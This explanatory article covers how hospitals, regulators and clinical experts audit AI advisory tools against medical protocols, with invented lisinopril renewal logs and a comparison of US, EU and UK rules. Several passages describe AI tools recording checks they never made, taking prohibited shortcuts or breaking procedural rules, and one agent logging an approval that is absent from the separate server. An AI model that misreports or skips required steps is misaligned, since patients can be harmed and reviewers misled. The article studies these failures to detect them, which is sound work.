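# How reviewers check that clinical AI advisory tools follow medical protocols

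## What does it mean for an AI tool to follow a clinical protocol?

An AI advisory tool is software that recommends a clinical action, such as a test, treatment, referral or prescription renewal, to a clinician or directly to a patient. Some tools apply a few fixed rules, while the newest run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Hospitals and governments usually want these tools to follow a written procedure, and someone has to check whether they do.

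Three kinds of reviewer check whether a tool follows a protocol. A hospital needs to know whether the tool follows the hospital's rules when advising on its patients. A regulator needs to know whether the tool stays within the terms on which the regulator let it operate. A clinical expert, usually a physician or pharmacist engaged by the hospital or regulator, reads individual cases and judges the advice. A hospital may be able to pull the tool's records, while an expert often gets only a case summary and a recommendation.

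They all check *adherence*, which here means carrying out the steps that apply to the case, following the required order if there is one, and acting on the results.

### Guidelines, protocols and pathways

A guideline is a set of recommendations for a condition that an expert body writes from the evidence and publishes. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, adopted a definition that calls for a systematic review of the evidence and a weighing of the benefits and harms of the alternatives (Kredo, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2016, *Guide to clinical practice guidelines*). A protocol is narrower and stricter, and consists of the specific steps, limits and exceptions that a hospital, regulator or contract requires in a defined situation. Morosan, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Protocol Adherence in Emergency Departments and Evidence-Based Strategies*, describe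 it as a more prescriptive sequence of actions that turns recommendations into local practice. A care pathway sets out the order and timing of care across several professions for one group of patients, such as people with a hip fracture.

Kredo and colleagues, however, found no common agreement about what these words mean, so a reviewer has to look at what a document obliges people to do, not at its title. "Consider monitoring kidney function" is nearly impossible to fail, but "Do not renew without a kidney result less than 365 days old" is easy to fail, and anyone can tell when that has happened. To turn the first instruction into the second, somebody had to decide which test to require, how recent the result must be, and what to do if there is none. A later section covers how guidelines are turned into criteria and scores.

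"Adherence" has several meanings. In the 58 publications that Morosan and colleagues reviewed, it could mean that an institution had adopted a protocol, that clinicians behaved as it required, that individual steps were completed, or that every step in a bundle was completed. A bundle is a small set of practices that staff are meant to carry out together. Morosan and colleagues treated these meanings as distinct because their units, denominators and thresholds differ. A tool that completes four out of five steps in every case scores 80% if steps are counted and zero if fully completed cases are counted.

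The denominator needs care because not every step applies to every patient. For example, a tool that does not ask a 70-year-old man about pregnancy has not missed a step. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking procedures in general, counts only the obligations that are active for the case. It leaves out branches that do not apply and keeps any check that must come before an active step.

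### What a reviewer can inspect in each kind of tool

The oldest kind of tool runs on fixed rules. People translate a guideline's logic into conditions that a computer can apply, such as "if potassium is above the limit, do not renew". Pardoux and Kerasidou (2025) note in *Compliance with Clinical Guidelines and AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* that most clinical decision support took this form before machine learning spread in the 2010s. A reviewer can read the rules and compare them with the protocol line by line. The reviewer still has to check that the rules are current and receive the right data.

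A risk predictor, by contrast, learns patterns from past patients' records and outputs a number, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis. Nothing inside it corresponds to a step in a protocol. The reviewer can inspect the inputs, the score, the threshold at which the score triggers advice, and the tool's accuracy on earlier patients. Pardoux and Kerasidou knew of no database limited to cases in which clinicians followed the guideline, which might be used to train such a model to adhere to it. They point out that even with such training, some models would still produce made-up information.

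A language model writes its advice as prose. Reviewers can inspect its prompt and output, as well as any guideline passages the system retrieved before answering. In their review *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology*, van Kruijsdijk, Pieters and colleagues (2026) conclude that supplying the guideline text in this way makes the output easier to verify. However, a model can receive the right passage and not apply it. Some models also produce a reasoning trace, a text that sets out steps towards the answer, but the model may not have reached its answer by those steps. Whether language models follow guidelines better or worse than the older rule-based tools remains an open question, as van Kruijsdijk and colleagues found no study that compared the two.

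Some systems also query the patient's record, place orders and send messages, usually with a language model choosing each action. This gives reviewers more evidence, because actions leave traces outside the model's own text. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests such agents in an electronic health record, checks whether the agent queried the necessary data. A program then searches the record server for an order with the right drug, dose and frequency. Written assessments are harder to check, so the benchmark uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output against set criteria.

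### Three questions about one renewal

An example will help here. It is an invented illustration and not clinical guidance. A tool handles requests to renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium and can harm a fetus. Under its protocol the tool may renew only after it has

1. confirmed that the dose in the request is the dose the patient now takes;
2. found potassium and kidney-function results from the past year, both within the protocol's limits;
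3. asked about pregnancy, where that could apply;
4. checked the patient's other drugs for interactions.

If any check fails, or the tool cannot complete it, the tool escalates, which means that it hands the case to a human clinician.

In a run that follows the protocol, a 41-year-old woman asks for more of her 10 mg tablets. The tool confirms the 10 mg dose in her prescription record. It queries the laboratory system, which returns potassium and kidney results from four months ago, both within limits. It asks whether she is or might be pregnant, and she answers no. It retrieves her medication list and finds no interacting drug. It then renews the prescription. The audit log, a time-stamped record the system makes as it runs, has an entry for each check.

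Now suppose the same woman sends the same request, and the tool makes the other checks as before but never contacts the laboratory system. It writes "kidney function reviewed" in its note and renews the prescription. The advice is the same, and it is correct for her because her record contains normal results. But the tool can write the same sentence about the next patient, who may have had no blood test for three years.

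A reviewer can put three separate questions to a run like this:

- *Match*: did the advice match the answer that the protocol gives for this case?
- *Completion*: did the tool do the required steps?
- *Influence*: did those steps determine the advice?

The run without the laboratory query passes on match but fails on completion. A failure of influence is harder to see. A version of the tool could fetch both results every time but ignore them, renewing almost any familiar drug at a familiar dose. Its log would look perfect, and someone would find the defect only by running the case again with a potassium result above the limit and seeing the tool still renew.

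*Superficial compliance* covers both defects: the output passes on match, although a required step did not happen or had no effect on the advice. The term does not imply intent. A language model may write "kidney function reviewed" simply because clinical notes often contain similar phrases. The problem also occurs outside software. Teymourifar (2026), in *Technological advancements and the use of key performance indicators in hospital management*, describes hospitals that adapt to a target in ways that improve the figure but little else.

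Some research on language models and guidelines measures only match. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), an LLM judge gives a conversation a 1 for adherence if the model's answer contains the expected recommendation and a 0 otherwise. That is a fair test of whether a model brings up the right recommendation, but it would give both runs of the lisinopril tool a 1.

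The available counts of how often an AI tool reaches the required outcome but breaks the rules for getting there come from related tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on a patient's behalf in long administrative cases. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921, more than a quarter. The most common fault was a missing permission (164 runs), followed by an action or message without evidence to support it (126), and some runs had both. On the hardest cases, almost half of the runs that reached every outcome had taken an invalid route.

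*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had 16 systems investigate 750 cases from real hospital records and answer questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The systems gave the correct verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When the researchers counted only correct verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut, the scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking of the systems changed. The systems audited records and did not advise on treatment, so the figures don't carry over to a renewal tool. They are still a reason not to assume that a system that gives a correct answer reached it properly.

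Completion can be a weak test if the reviewer requires too few of the steps. *One Step at a Time* (2026), which measures how well language-model agents follow standard operating procedures, counts a run as adherent if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. This threshold is meant to avoid failing correct runs on procedures that branch. But if each of the four lisinopril checks took one tool call, a run that skipped both the blood results and the pregnancy question would still pass.

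Judging whether a step was completed requires evidence of what happened, which is scarce when humans do the work. *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals’ response* reports on a guideline for suspected child abuse. All 49 professionals who answered a survey said they carried out its risk assessment, but the step was almost never in the children's records. They may have done it without recording it, or they may have given the answer that sounded right. Reviewers may get better evidence from software, provided it logs its actions as they occur.

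### When departing from the protocol is right

A tool can pass on all three questions and still give poor advice, because the protocol may be wrong for the patient. Kredo and colleagues note that guidelines go out of date at different rates. Guidelines also conflict. Pardoux and Kerasidou describe a patient with several illnesses, where the treatment for one makes another worse, and a clinic that cannot yet offer the treatment the current guideline recommends.

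Clinicians regularly depart from guidelines for such reasons, and it is often unclear how to classify these departures. In the interviews behind *Clinical practice guideline adherence in oncology*, a third of the Australian cancer clinicians described modifying recommendations according to how much treatment they thought a patient could tolerate. The researchers could not tell from the interviews whether the guideline allowed this variation or whether it was non-adherence. *The adherence paradox*, a German-led argument about breast cancer care, attributes better five-year survival partly to deliberate departures that expert panels discussed and agreed on. Its cohorts date from 1996–97 and 2003–04, and more than the panels changed between those periods, so the causal claim is much weaker than the point that a departure can be a considered decision.

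Two audits show that a count of departures from a guideline doesn't tell reviewers how many were justified. In a study by Persell and colleagues, summarised in Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010), American physicians recorded a reason whenever they made a medical exception to a quality measure. A peer panel judged 93.6% of 614 such exceptions appropriate and 3.1% inappropriate. In the Indian outpatient study *Rationality of Prescriptions by Rational Use of Medicine Consensus Approach*, 623 prescriptions (98.9% of the total) departed from the standard guideline, and a committee found only 60 of them acceptable. The settings have little in common, but the difference that matters for an audit is that the American panel reviewed exceptions physicians had consciously declared, while the Indian committee reviewed every prescription, whether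 or not the prescriber had the guideline in mind.

A justified departure needs a reason specific to the case, recorded at the time, that a competent reviewer would accept. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* gives physicians similar advice on legal grounds, because a written justification proves that the physician knew the guideline and chose to depart from it. Without such a reason, the departure is a failure even if the patient comes to no harm. Suppose a patient taking lisinopril had her last blood test 13 months ago and has two tablets left. The protocol requires the tool to escalate. The clinician who receives the case might justifiably depart from the protocol by prescribing a short supply while the patient has a new test, and writing down why. If the tool instead renews the prescription for a year without mentioning the old result, it has failed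 to follow the protocol.

There is disagreement about whether the tool itself should ever depart from the protocol. Pardoux and Kerasidou argue against building tools that can only produce guideline-compliant advice. They would rather the tool show a non-compliant option and point out the discrepancy, so that clinician and patient can weigh it. This is sensible when a clinician reads the advice before anything happens, but not when the tool issues the renewal itself, because nobody would see the warning in time. It is better for that kind of tool to escalate the case, and some conditions have to be hard stops, where the tool must not proceed regardless of the other details of the case. A reported pregnancy would be an obvious candidate in the lisinopril protocol.

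Clinicians' departure from a guideline also does not by itself excuse a tool's departure in the same case. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared the chatbot with a hospital's panel of cancer specialists on 30 cases. Both adhered fully in 17. Where the panel departed from the guideline, the chatbot was more likely to depart as well, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the cases were complex or left room for discretion. That may be so, but the panel had considered the individual patient, and the chatbot may have departed for a different reason.

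### The tool's adherence and the clinician's

When a clinician stands between the tool and the patient, the tool's adherence to the protocol has to be measured separately from the clinician's. The clinician may override a tool that followed the protocol or correct one that didn't, and the patient's chart records only the combined result. Van Kruijsdijk and colleagues cite a randomised trial in China in which a decision-support system for high blood pressure increased adherence to recommended therapy by 15.2%. This figure describes the treatment patients received once their clinicians had the system, so it doesn't show how faithfully the software carried out each step.

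Pardoux and Kerasidou would treat compliance as a property of the whole clinical decision-making process, with the tool as one support among several. This is a persuasive account of good care, but an audit based on it can miss the tool's defects. If a careful clinician corrects every error, the process looks sound, and the defects stay hidden until she is in a hurry and misses one. A reviewer therefore needs the tool's advice and log as they stood before the clinician acted, and a separate record of what the clinician did.

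Suppose a physician has to sign each lisinopril renewal, and she receives the one from the run with no laboratory query. If she looks up the kidney result herself before signing, the patient's care has followed the protocol even though the tool did not. If she signs because the note reads "kidney function reviewed", nobody has checked the patient's kidney function.

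## Who has to check, and what do the rules require?

No general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires anyone to prove that an AI advisory tool carried out the steps of a given clinical protocol. Regulators ask manufacturers to show that a product is safe and performs as they claim, and they ask hospitals, to varying degrees, to supervise it. A hospital that wants to know whether its lisinopril tool fetches the potassium result usually has to demand the evidence by contract and do the check itself. The rules help determine which documents and records exist for that check.

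American law requires the least. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) note in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* that the United States has no law formally requiring independent audits of clinical AI. It does have a medical device regulator, a certification scheme for health-record software, and voluntary guidance.

### Which tools the FDA reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance does not bind companies, but it shows which products the FDA intends to regulate as devices.

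Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the full text, sets out four conditions. A tool escapes device status only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring instruments.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result in the patient's record or a published guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
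4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first two conditions separate tools that look similar. A potassium result in the record is medical information, but software that calculates the potassium level from an instrument's raw signal is a device. A single blood glucose result is also medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. A renewal tool that reads the latest blood test from the record therefore meets both conditions, and an alarm that analyses hourly oxygen readings does not.

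The third condition excludes tools for patients. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers as a device, although under other policies it chooses not to enforce the device rules against some low-risk products. The lisinopril tool that deals directly with a patient would be on the device side of the line. It would also fail because it issues the renewal itself. A version that showed a physician a suggested renewal, with the blood results and their dates, could probably stay outside. (States can add terms of their own, as Utah has done in its agreements with companies.)

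The FDA relaxed this third condition in 2026. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists clearer permission for single recommendations among the three main changes from the 2022 version. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The guidance's examples include software that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway for a clinician to review. The change matters for protocols because they often permit only one action.

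Urgency affects whether the FDA treats software as a device. Software remains a device if it recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury, predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, or sounds an alarm for sepsis. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It expects this bias to be worse when a clinician has no time to consider other information.

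For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, list the inputs the tool needs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and tested it. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including any missing data. If the advice comes from a guideline, the clinician should be able to see which guideline it is and its date or version.

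Two examples in the guidance show how much detail the FDA expects. A tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease meets the condition because it names the guidelines, describes how the patient's data match the criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected data were missing. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not meet the condition, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. It does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, and the clinician cannot see which variables mattered most to the recommendation.

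The kidney tool's display is close to what a reviewer of adherence would want. But the FDA asks only that a clinician be able to review the basis of the advice. It does not ask for proof that clinicians review it, although it notes that some developers may need usability testing. It also does not ask for proof that the basis shown produced the advice, and with a language model it may not have. If the developer concludes that its tool is exempt, the FDA will not normally have examined the tool before a hospital buys it.

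Regulators ask whether tools that remain devices are safe and effective for their intended use. A manufacturer that claims its product applies a named protocol ought to test that claim. If it claims only that the product predicts a risk or suggests a treatment, good overall accuracy may be enough, and the regulator has no particular protocol to compare the product with.

General-purpose chatbots are an awkward case because a clinician can ask one for a diagnosis whatever its developer intended. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, found that two popular models could be induced to give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any language model as a decision-support device.

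### What American hospitals must find out for themselves

A second federal body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the criteria for certifying electronic health-record software. Certification is nominally voluntary for developers, but health care providers must use certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programme. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software, according to survey data in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

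From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about the tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them the developer, funding source, revision date, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the resulting "model card" to a nutrition label. Developers also had to carry out risk management for these tools.

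ONC has now withdrawn both requirements. Its new rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but after public comment it removed 14, revised seven and kept 39. One of the revised criteria covers decision support, and it will no longer require source attributes or risk management, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that the rule also removes an annual review requirement, and that a further proposal, HTI-6, could follow before the end of the year.

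The 31 attributes were useful to a reviewer preparing to check a tool, though none was evidence that the tool followed a protocol. A reviewer who learns that the developer last revised a tool in 2023, or that it is not intended for use in pregnancy, knows where to start comparing it with the hospital's protocol. Once the rule takes effect, the hospital will have to get such facts by agreement with the vendor.

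One surviving duty is more directly useful to an auditor. Certified software must still let users give feedback on "evidence-based" decision support. Under the 2023 rule that created the duty, the software must be able to export that feedback along with the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This records what the clinician did with the advice in each case, but not how the tool produced it. The duty also does not cover "predictive" tools, which include software that learned from data. In practice, it covers older tools, whose rules a reviewer can read anyway, but not those built on language models.

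In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. They advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, to validate it in the setting where staff will use it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards, with more effort where the risk to patients is greater. They also encourage confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance does not require a test against a protocol, but local validation is the obvious place for one, since only the hospital knows which blood results its protocol requires and where its record system stores them.

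### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the FDA's fourth condition, so a clinician's ability to review a tool's reasoning does not by itself exempt the tool from medical-device law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, where IIa is the second-lowest of the four main risk classes. For these classes, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products) must examine the manufacturer's evidence. Manufacturers already have to manage risks, evaluate clinical performance and monitor the product once it is on sale. As in the United States, the test is whether the product safely does what its manufacturer intends, so a protocol matters only if it is part of the intended purpose.

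The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, as it does for most AI advisory tools. As Al-Horani and Tadesse note, the Act mandates post-market monitoring and continuous risk management for most clinical applications, but most of these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, such as triaging emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety law, including medical device software.

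Even after that date, most of the high-risk duties may not apply directly to medical devices, because a separate revision of the device rules, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would move devices to a different part of the Act. Tools already on the market when the duties begin are also largely exempt until their manufacturers significantly change the design.

Four articles of the Act are relevant to an audit. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the Act does not list which events or fields medical tools must record. A log could meet such a general requirement and still omit the query to the laboratory system. The next section covers what a log needs to contain.

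Article 19 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Six months is short for clinical work. A hospital that audits once a year could find half the logs gone, and a patient harmed by a missed blood test may not complain until even later. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation describes how the system is built and tested, not what it did for individual patients.

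Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people in charge of it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The FDA considers automation bias when deciding which tools need review, whereas the EU requires providers to address it in the design.

Article 26 also sets out the hospital's main duties. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and monitor how the system works. If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Because the hospital must follow the instructions, part of a protocol can indirectly become legally binding. If the instructions for the lisinopril tool prohibit it from handling requests from pregnant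 patients, a hospital that lets it do so has breached the Act. However, the hospital's own stricter rule, for example that blood results must be less than 365 days old, does not become binding in this way.

A hospital can also end up with the manufacturer's duties. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to advise on prescriptions could be responsible for the tool's logging and for designing it so that people can oversee it, as well as for supervising the staff who use it.

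The Act and device law are meant to work together. The manufacturer can add the AI evidence to the file it already prepares for the device rules, and the notified body examines both in one assessment. This outside check takes place mainly at the manufacturer, with the manufacturer's test cases. The notified body does not visit each hospital to see whether the tool follows the local protocol.

### The United Kingdom

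The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Since June 2025, its rules for Great Britain have required manufacturers to monitor devices on the market more systematically and to report serious incidents. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators test ways of producing evidence for AI devices. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. As elsewhere, device law covers safety and performance but not local protocols.

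The NHS in England has two further standards, which apply to health IT whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the system. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management.

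A hazard log lists the ways the system could harm a patient. For each hazard, it gives the possible causes and consequences, an estimate of the risk, the measures that reduce it, and the risk that remains. The safety case is an argument, based on this material and supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to release or put into use. Both documents must be updated when the system changes.

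In the lisinopril example, one hazard would be that the tool renews the drug for a patient whose potassium is dangerously high. The hospital might record a control that stops the tool from renewing the drug without a recent potassium result within limits. The hospital then needs evidence that this control works, such as a test in which the result is missing or too high.

This is the nearest that any of these regimes comes to requiring evidence of adherence. Because it is based on risk, it covers only the protocol steps that somebody has identified as protecting patients from harm. It also depends on the people who write the log foreseeing how the tool could fail. If nobody thinks of the case in which the tool fetches a result and ignores it, nobody will test for it.

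### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who checks | When | What evidence | Adherence to a protocol? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, tools that are devices | FDA, from the manufacturer's evidence | Usually before sale | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use | Only if the manufacturer claims it | Warning letter, seizure, court order |
| FDA, exempt tools | The clinician | Before acting on the advice | The basis of the recommendation | No | None, unless the tool turns out to be a device |
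| ONC certification, from 28 December 2026 | Bodies that certify the software | At certification and in later surveillance | For evidence-based tools, a working feedback function | No | Loss of certification |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | The hospital | Before and during use | Local validation and monitoring | If the hospital chooses | None |
| EU device law | Manufacturer and notified body | Before sale and at intervals | Clinical evaluation, risk management, surveillance | Only if it is part of the intended purpose | Loss of certificate, removal from the market |
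| EU AI Act, from 2 August 2028 for devices | Manufacturer, notified body and hospital | Before sale and during use | Logs, human oversight, monitoring | No, but logs may help to show it | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches |
| MHRA device rules | Manufacturer, with an outside body for higher-risk devices | Before sale and during use | Safety, performance, incident reports | Only if it is part of the intended purpose | Removal from the market, prosecution |
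| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Safety officers at the manufacturer and the NHS organisation | Before release or use, and after changes | Hazard log and safety case | For steps that control a hazard | No set fine; NHS buyers can refuse the product |

### How strict should the rules be?

The main argument for light rules is that delay and cost keep useful tools from patients. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the FDA's January changes as a move to get more products to market faster, without prior review, and into wider use. In the Chinese blood-pressure trial in the previous section, decision support raised adherence to recommended therapy, which suggests that patients can receive worse care while they wait for a useful tool.

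ONC makes a similar argument. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's commentary on the rule, ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. The federal health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but hospitals may not see the money. Legal 500 reports that ONC assumes in its analysis that developers will spend the savings on innovation rather than on lower prices.

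Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but argues that the main readers were always the committees that choose and supervise a hospital's software. It says these committees needed the cards as evidence before purchase and as a record of what the vendor had promised. The buyers seem to have agreed, since TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion as it was.

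Another argument for stricter rules is that tools get worse even when nobody changes them. Al-Horani and Tadesse review evidence that clinical models lose accuracy as patients, equipment and treatment change, and they call for continuous monitoring. They propose specific triggers, such as a review when a standard measure of a model's ability to tell patients apart falls by more than 5%. These triggers are not legal limits, and they would catch only some failures to follow a protocol. If a hospital shortens the permitted age of a blood test from twelve months to six, a tool that still applies the old limit no longer follows the protocol, but its accuracy statistics may not change.

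Official checks found problems in Medicare's trial of AI for prior authorisation, in which software helps decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. Nonalgorithmic reports on records of the trial that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%. Some of that gap may be harmless if the software was designed to pass doubtful requests to a person. The trial also concerns payment decisions rather than clinical advice. But the public learned of the problems only because the agency had kept records and the lawsuit led to their release.

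The argument from clinician responsibility is harder to settle. A physician is responsible for the prescriptions she signs, and it is reasonable to let her use software whose advice she can judge. From the screen, she can often judge whether the advice matches the protocol, but not whether the software completed the required checks or whether they influenced its advice. Holding her responsible for a skipped or ignored check does not enable her to detect it.

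This points to a fairly narrow rule requiring whoever supplies the tool to give the hospital records of what the tool did in each case. It would not require the FDA to review every guideline tool before sale, and it would not bring back the 31 attributes. A large hospital system may be able to get these records by contract, but a small rural hospital with one record vendor and no AI committee has much less power to demand them.

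## What must be recorded for an audit to be possible?

A hospital negotiating access to a tool's records should ask for enough to let a reviewer reconstruct, for each recommendation, what information the tool had, what it did, what it displayed and what the clinician did next. At least one of the records for each recommendation should come from a system other than the tool, so that the reviewer isn't relying only on what the tool recorded.

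*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a log format with one record for each time a person or another program calls an AI model. Each record has nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The paper reports four deployments in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States, which produced between 3,406 and 2.9 million records each. None of the deployed tools recommended treatment under a protocol, so the list below adapts MedLog's fields to the lisinopril example.

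| What to record | Audit question that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Patient data as the tool received them, with the date of each result | Was the potassium result recent enough, and within limits, at that moment? |
| Model version, prompt version and settings | Did the same system produce the advice in March and in June? |
| Protocol version | Which age limit for blood tests applied that day? |
| Passages retrieved from the protocol or guideline | Did the tool receive the rule that applied to this patient? |
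| Calls to other systems, and what came back | Did the tool query the laboratory system, and did it get an answer? |
| Output shown | What did the physician or patient read? |
| What the clinician did | Did she accept, change or reject the advice? |
| Reason for any override | Did she correct an error, or make an exception for this patient? |
| Time of each event | Did the checks come before the renewal? |
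| A case identifier on every entry | Which laboratory query belongs to which renewal? |

The record must contain a copy of the patient data the tool received, or a reference to that specific version, because charts change. If the laboratory corrects a potassium result a week later, a reviewer who opens the chart will see a number the tool never received.

An audit needs the time of each result as well as its value. In an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged the predictions of a model for organ failure. Among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last laboratory measurement rose from under 2 hours to over 22. A clinician might have found the falling score reassuring, even though it reflected only old data. The model's developers had checked for this effect before deployment and reported that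 it was minor, but they had excluded the time points where key measurements were missing.

For a language model, the record must include more than the version. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* points out that the output also depends on the prompt, the surrounding context and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the wording varies between runs. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* used a fixed prompt template and recorded the model identifier that OpenAI's interface returned. The returned identifier is safer to record than the name the tool requested, because a general name can point to different versions over time.

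MedLog has no separate field for the protocol's version, so a hospital should add one. The hospital should also make the internal artifacts field compulsory, which Noori and colleagues leave optional. Retrieved passages and the steps of an agent's run belong in that field, and reviewers need them to audit adherence.

The log must record calls to other systems even when they fail. A laboratory query may time out, find no result or return a normal result. The log must show which happened, because the lisinopril protocol requires the tool to escalate in the first two cases. MedLog opens its record when the model starts running, so a record exists even if the run crashes.

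The reason for an override is easy to leave out because recording it takes the clinician's time. In the Vietnamese deployment for monitoring tetanus patients, the log showed whether staff had handled or ignored each alert. Staff ignored more alerts in the most severe cases, but Noori and colleagues could not tell whether they had alert fatigue, were unsure what the alerts meant, or could already see how ill the patient was. A reviewer has the same problem when a physician rejects a renewal without giving a reason.

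### Two logs of the same request

Here are two invented logs for the 41-year-old woman who asks for more lisinopril. In the first run the tool makes all four checks.

```
RUN A   14 September 2026   case 2071-A
protocol v3.2   model build 0826   prompt v14

09:14:02  request received: lisinopril 10 mg daily
09:14:03  prescription record queried: 10 mg daily
09:14:04  laboratory system queried: potassium 4.4 mmol/L,
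          kidney function (eGFR) 92, both 12 May 2026
09:14:31  pregnancy question answered: no
09:14:32  medication list queried: no interacting drug
09:14:34  note written: "kidney function reviewed"
09:14:34  prescription renewed
```

In the second run the tool never contacts the laboratory system.

```
RUN B   14 September 2026   case 2071-B
protocol v3.2   model build 0826   prompt v14

09:20:11  request received: lisinopril 10 mg daily
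09:20:12  prescription record queried: 10 mg daily
09:20:39  pregnancy question answered: no
09:20:40  medication list queried: no interacting drug
09:20:42  note written: "kidney function reviewed"
09:20:42  prescription renewed
```

In the second log, no entry before the note contains a kidney result, so the note has no visible support.

Before calling the note false, the reviewer should rule out two other explanations. First, the tool might have received the result another way, for instance in a patient summary that the hospital's software put into the prompt. The reviewer can find this in the stored inputs. Second, the tool might have made the query but failed to log it. To find out, the reviewer needs the laboratory system's own log for 09:20. If that log is complete and contains no query from the tool, the check did not happen. If it contains one, the tool's log is unreliable, which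 may be a bigger problem.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general method. Before anyone reads a record, the auditor fixes the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding whether a claim is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". In Zhao's constructed example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log holds a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of one. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's statement. For another email, the verdict is undecidable because the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration.

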